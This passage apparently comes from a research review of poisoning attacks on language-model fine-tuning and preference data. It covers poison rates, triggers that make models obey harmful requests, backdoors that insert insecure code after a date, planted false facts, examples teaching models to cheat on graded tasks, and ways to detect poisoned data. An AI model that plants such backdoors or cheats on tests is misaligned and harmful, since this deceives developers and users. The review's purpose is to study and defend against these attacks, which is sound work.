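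Longer training examples weaken the attack, even though they have more room for the word. Sun and colleagues suggest that one word makes up less of a longer example and so has less influence on training. But length alone does not reliably prevent the attack. In a follow-up at 1,000 words, they changed only the word's position in the example, and success rose from 13% to 46% for a year and from 15% to 56% for a place. The type of request also affects success. Poem requests, which were about three words long, left far more freedom over the content than story requests that listed the facts to include, where success averaged 12%.

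Some of these successes may have little to do with the poison. Clean models never produced the target words on unrelated tasks, but even without poisoning, a poem is much more likely than a translation to mention an animal.

Unlike the image poisons, which often failed against an unfamiliar network, this attack needs no copy of the victim's model, but its success depends heavily on how the victim trains. Average success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the victim updated every weight. The team thinks LoRA concentrates the poison's influence. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and a higher learning rate alone made poisoning easier in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Computing the training loss on the requests as well as the responses also cut average success, from 38.6% to 17.7%.

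### Poisoned preferences

In preference training, the attacker has less direct control. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, a contractor writes harmful requests that end in a trigger and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The contractor wants the model to obey any harmful request when the trigger is present. Harmful requests don't look suspicious in this data because developers collect them to teach refusals.

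The poison must first corrupt the reward model, which proved easy. On requests with the trigger, a clean 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer response 73% of the time. Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, lowered that rate to 43%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a routine check would have missed the change.

Passing the behaviour on to the language model took ten times as much poison. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters started obeying requests containing the trigger only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough if the attacker targeted a single topic or the developer ran reinforcement learning for two passes over the data instead of one. Rando and Tramèr suspect that the method tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree. The attacker also cannot control the responses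 the model writes during reinforcement learning.

"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" concludes that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples, since two training passes at a 3% rate worked less well than one at 5%. That comparison can't settle the question, because a second pass repeats the same poisoned prompts instead of adding new ones, and the size of the dataset never changed. The attack also relies on the developer reusing the malicious contractor's prompts for reinforcement learning.

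Later work has produced both lower and higher figures. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a harmful backdoor through direct preference optimization (DPO), and another in which flipping 0.3% of labels, carefully chosen, was enough to manipulate a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

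The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows how a model can learn the poisoned preference without fully adopting the behaviour. After training on 10% poison, two models favoured the attacker's response in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1% and 7%, but they produced the attacker's behaviour on new requests only to a limited extent. A likely reason is in the loss that DPO lowers:

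−log σ(β[r(better) − r(worse)]).

Here r(y) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write response y than when training began, β is a constant, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two responses' r values matters, so training can succeed by making the "worse" response less likely while the attacker's response stays unlikely.

Votes from users can also change what a model states as fact. Hillel and colleagues invented an animal and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them about the animal. When they inserted false responses directly into the training data, the model chose the false description in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. These rates are an upper limit, because a real user can't insert responses. They report that prompts and votes alone also worked,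 for invented facts, fake financial news and insecure code. An attacker could easily cast a few hundred votes, but would find it much harder to supply a tenth of a popular chatbot's feedback.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues got mixed results on size. Larger models were easier to turn positive about a phrase, but the largest was the hardest to make fail at every task. With only a few models, they couldn't say much more. Bowen and colleagues therefore tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, in three situations:

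- **Malicious fine-tuning.** A customer mixes answers to harmful requests into harmless text to remove a model's refusals.
- **Imperfect curation.** Nobody attacks, but a company's training articles happen to be biased against a politician.
- **Deliberate contamination.** An outsider plants examples that teach a model to write insecure code once the date reaches a certain year.

Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Another model scored the behaviour from 0 to 1, and the team measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. They then fitted

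rise in score = series effect + poison-rate effect + β · log(number of weights).

Because the formula includes a series effect, it compares large and small models within the same series. The last column converts β into the effect of making a model ten times as large, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Situation | β | p-value | Extra rise for ten times the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious fine-tuning | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
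| Imperfect curation | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Deliberate contamination | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Model size had a clear but not huge effect in the first two situations. The evidence is weakest for contamination, the only situation in which an outsider poisons somebody else's data. Without the Gemma 2 series, which probably showed the opposite trend, the effect of size is significant in all three situations by the end of training, but excluding that series after seeing the results overstates the evidence.

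Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of model size, with a correlation of 0.05 after accounting for other factors. But they grouped models by size across different families, which can hide a trend within each family. Their results for poems look much like the earlier ones. Average success rose from 30% to 48% between the smallest and largest Qwen 2 models, with a peak of 52% in between, and from 34% to 47% in Qwen 3. In Gemma 2, it fell from 38% to 36%. These differences are small and come from few models, so they only hint that the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions.

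In the tests on OpenAI's service, which used models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o became almost as biased as the scale allowed. Only GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor moderately well, at the highest poison rate. Harmful answers are easier to recognise than biased ones, and OpenAI's checks blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after training on harmful answers but let the biased GPT-4o through.

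### What counts as success

An image attack succeeds if the classifier gives one picture one wrong label. Fendley and colleagues use "concrete task" for a fixed change to the output, such as a certain class or an inserted word, and "meta-task" for a goal that any output with the right property would meet, such as containing an insult. Attacks on post-training data pursue both kinds of task, and their measures of success are hard to compare.

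| Study | What the attacker wants | What counts as success | Poison count and rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | A positive view of any text with a chosen phrase | Negative texts classified as positive | 100 (about 2%) |
| Shu and colleagues | Promotion of a brand | The brand's name appears | 520 to 5,200 (1–10%) |
| Shu and colleagues | Refusal of ordinary requests | A refusal that gives a reason | 520 to 5,200 (1–10%) |
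| Rando and Tramèr | Obedience to harmful requests after a trigger | A clean reward model rates the responses as more harmful | About 2,100 (5%) |
| Hillel and colleagues | Belief in a false fact | The model chooses or states it | 200 (10%) |
| Bowen and colleagues | Harmful answers, political bias or insecure code | A rise in another model's score | 25 to 100 (0.5–2%) |
| Sun and colleagues | A certain word in a certain kind of text | The word appears | 10 (1%) |

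Counting a word is reliable, but the count can include outputs that don't serve the attacker's goal. In one brand mention that Shu and colleagues quote, the model calls the restaurant chain terrible, and their measure counts this as successful promotion. A judge's score comes closer to measuring what the attacker wants, but it depends on the judge and doesn't show how often a user would see the behaviour.

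### Checking contributed data

Because these datasets are small, a developer can examine them closely. Wan and colleagues looked for examples that a partly trained model still predicted poorly. Removing the worst 6.3% of the data caught half of their wrongly labelled poison, and retraining on the rest cut the attack's success from 92.8% to 35.2% while lowering accuracy by three points. The timing of this check matters because the model eventually learns the poison too. They ran it after two passes through the data. After six, catching half of the poison would have meant deleting 53% of the dataset.

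Looking for odd language is a less promising way to find poison when a language model wrote it. Measured by perplexity, the poisoned refusals in Shu and colleagues' study were slightly more fluent than the clean answers, and the brand promotions were only slightly less fluent than the clean answers.

Testing a contributed dataset by itself can also mislead. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from one named user and answered with long-obsolete names. The model then answered that user's general questions in a 19th-century manner only 8% of the time. After they added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate was 72%. In a more worrying version, the poisoned examples showed cheating on tasks under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Mixing in ordinary answers raised the rate of harmful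 or hostile responses under that prompt from 7% to 16%. Developers therefore need to train on the contributed data mixed with the rest of the training set, then test the model with prompts that share whatever the contributed examples have in common.
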